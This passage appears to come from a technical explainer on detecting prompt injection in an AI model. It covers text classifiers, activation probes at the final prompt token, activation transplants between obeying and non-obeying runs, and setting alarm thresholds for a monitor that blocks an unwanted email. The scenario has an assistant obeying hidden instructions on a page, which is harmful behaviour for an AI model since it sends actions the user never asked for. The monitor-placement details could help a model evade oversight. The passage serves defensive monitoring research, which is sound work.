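Some hidden instructions are worded more effectively than others, and a simple text classifier can reach 63% from the wording alone. Probes that read activations from the page do little better. At the final prompt token, the probe gains about 20 points, although the only new text is the template. The model has apparently computed something there that the classifier does not get from the words.

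**Does the model use the state?** For each pair, the developer takes the final-token state from the run in which the assistant obeyed and inserts it into the other run. This has to be done in the middle layers because a state inserted close to the output can change the first word of the reply regardless of what it encodes. For the same reason, the developer records whether the assistant sends the email.

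Suppose the transplant makes the assistant send it in 55% of pairs, while transplanting a state from another run in which the assistant didn't obey does so in 3%. Then the first state carries something that the decision depends on. If the same transplant at the end of the page has no effect, the page may still matter, because the final token can get the instruction from several positions.

The developer moves the probe to the final prompt token, which still leaves time to block the email because the assistant has not written anything yet. The developer also has to choose a new alarm threshold using realistic traffic, because obedience is much rarer there than in the test set and even a small false-positive rate could make most alarms false. If a later version of the assistant reasons in writing before it acts, the final prompt token may be too early, and the developer would have to repeat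 the position sweep over the reasoning.
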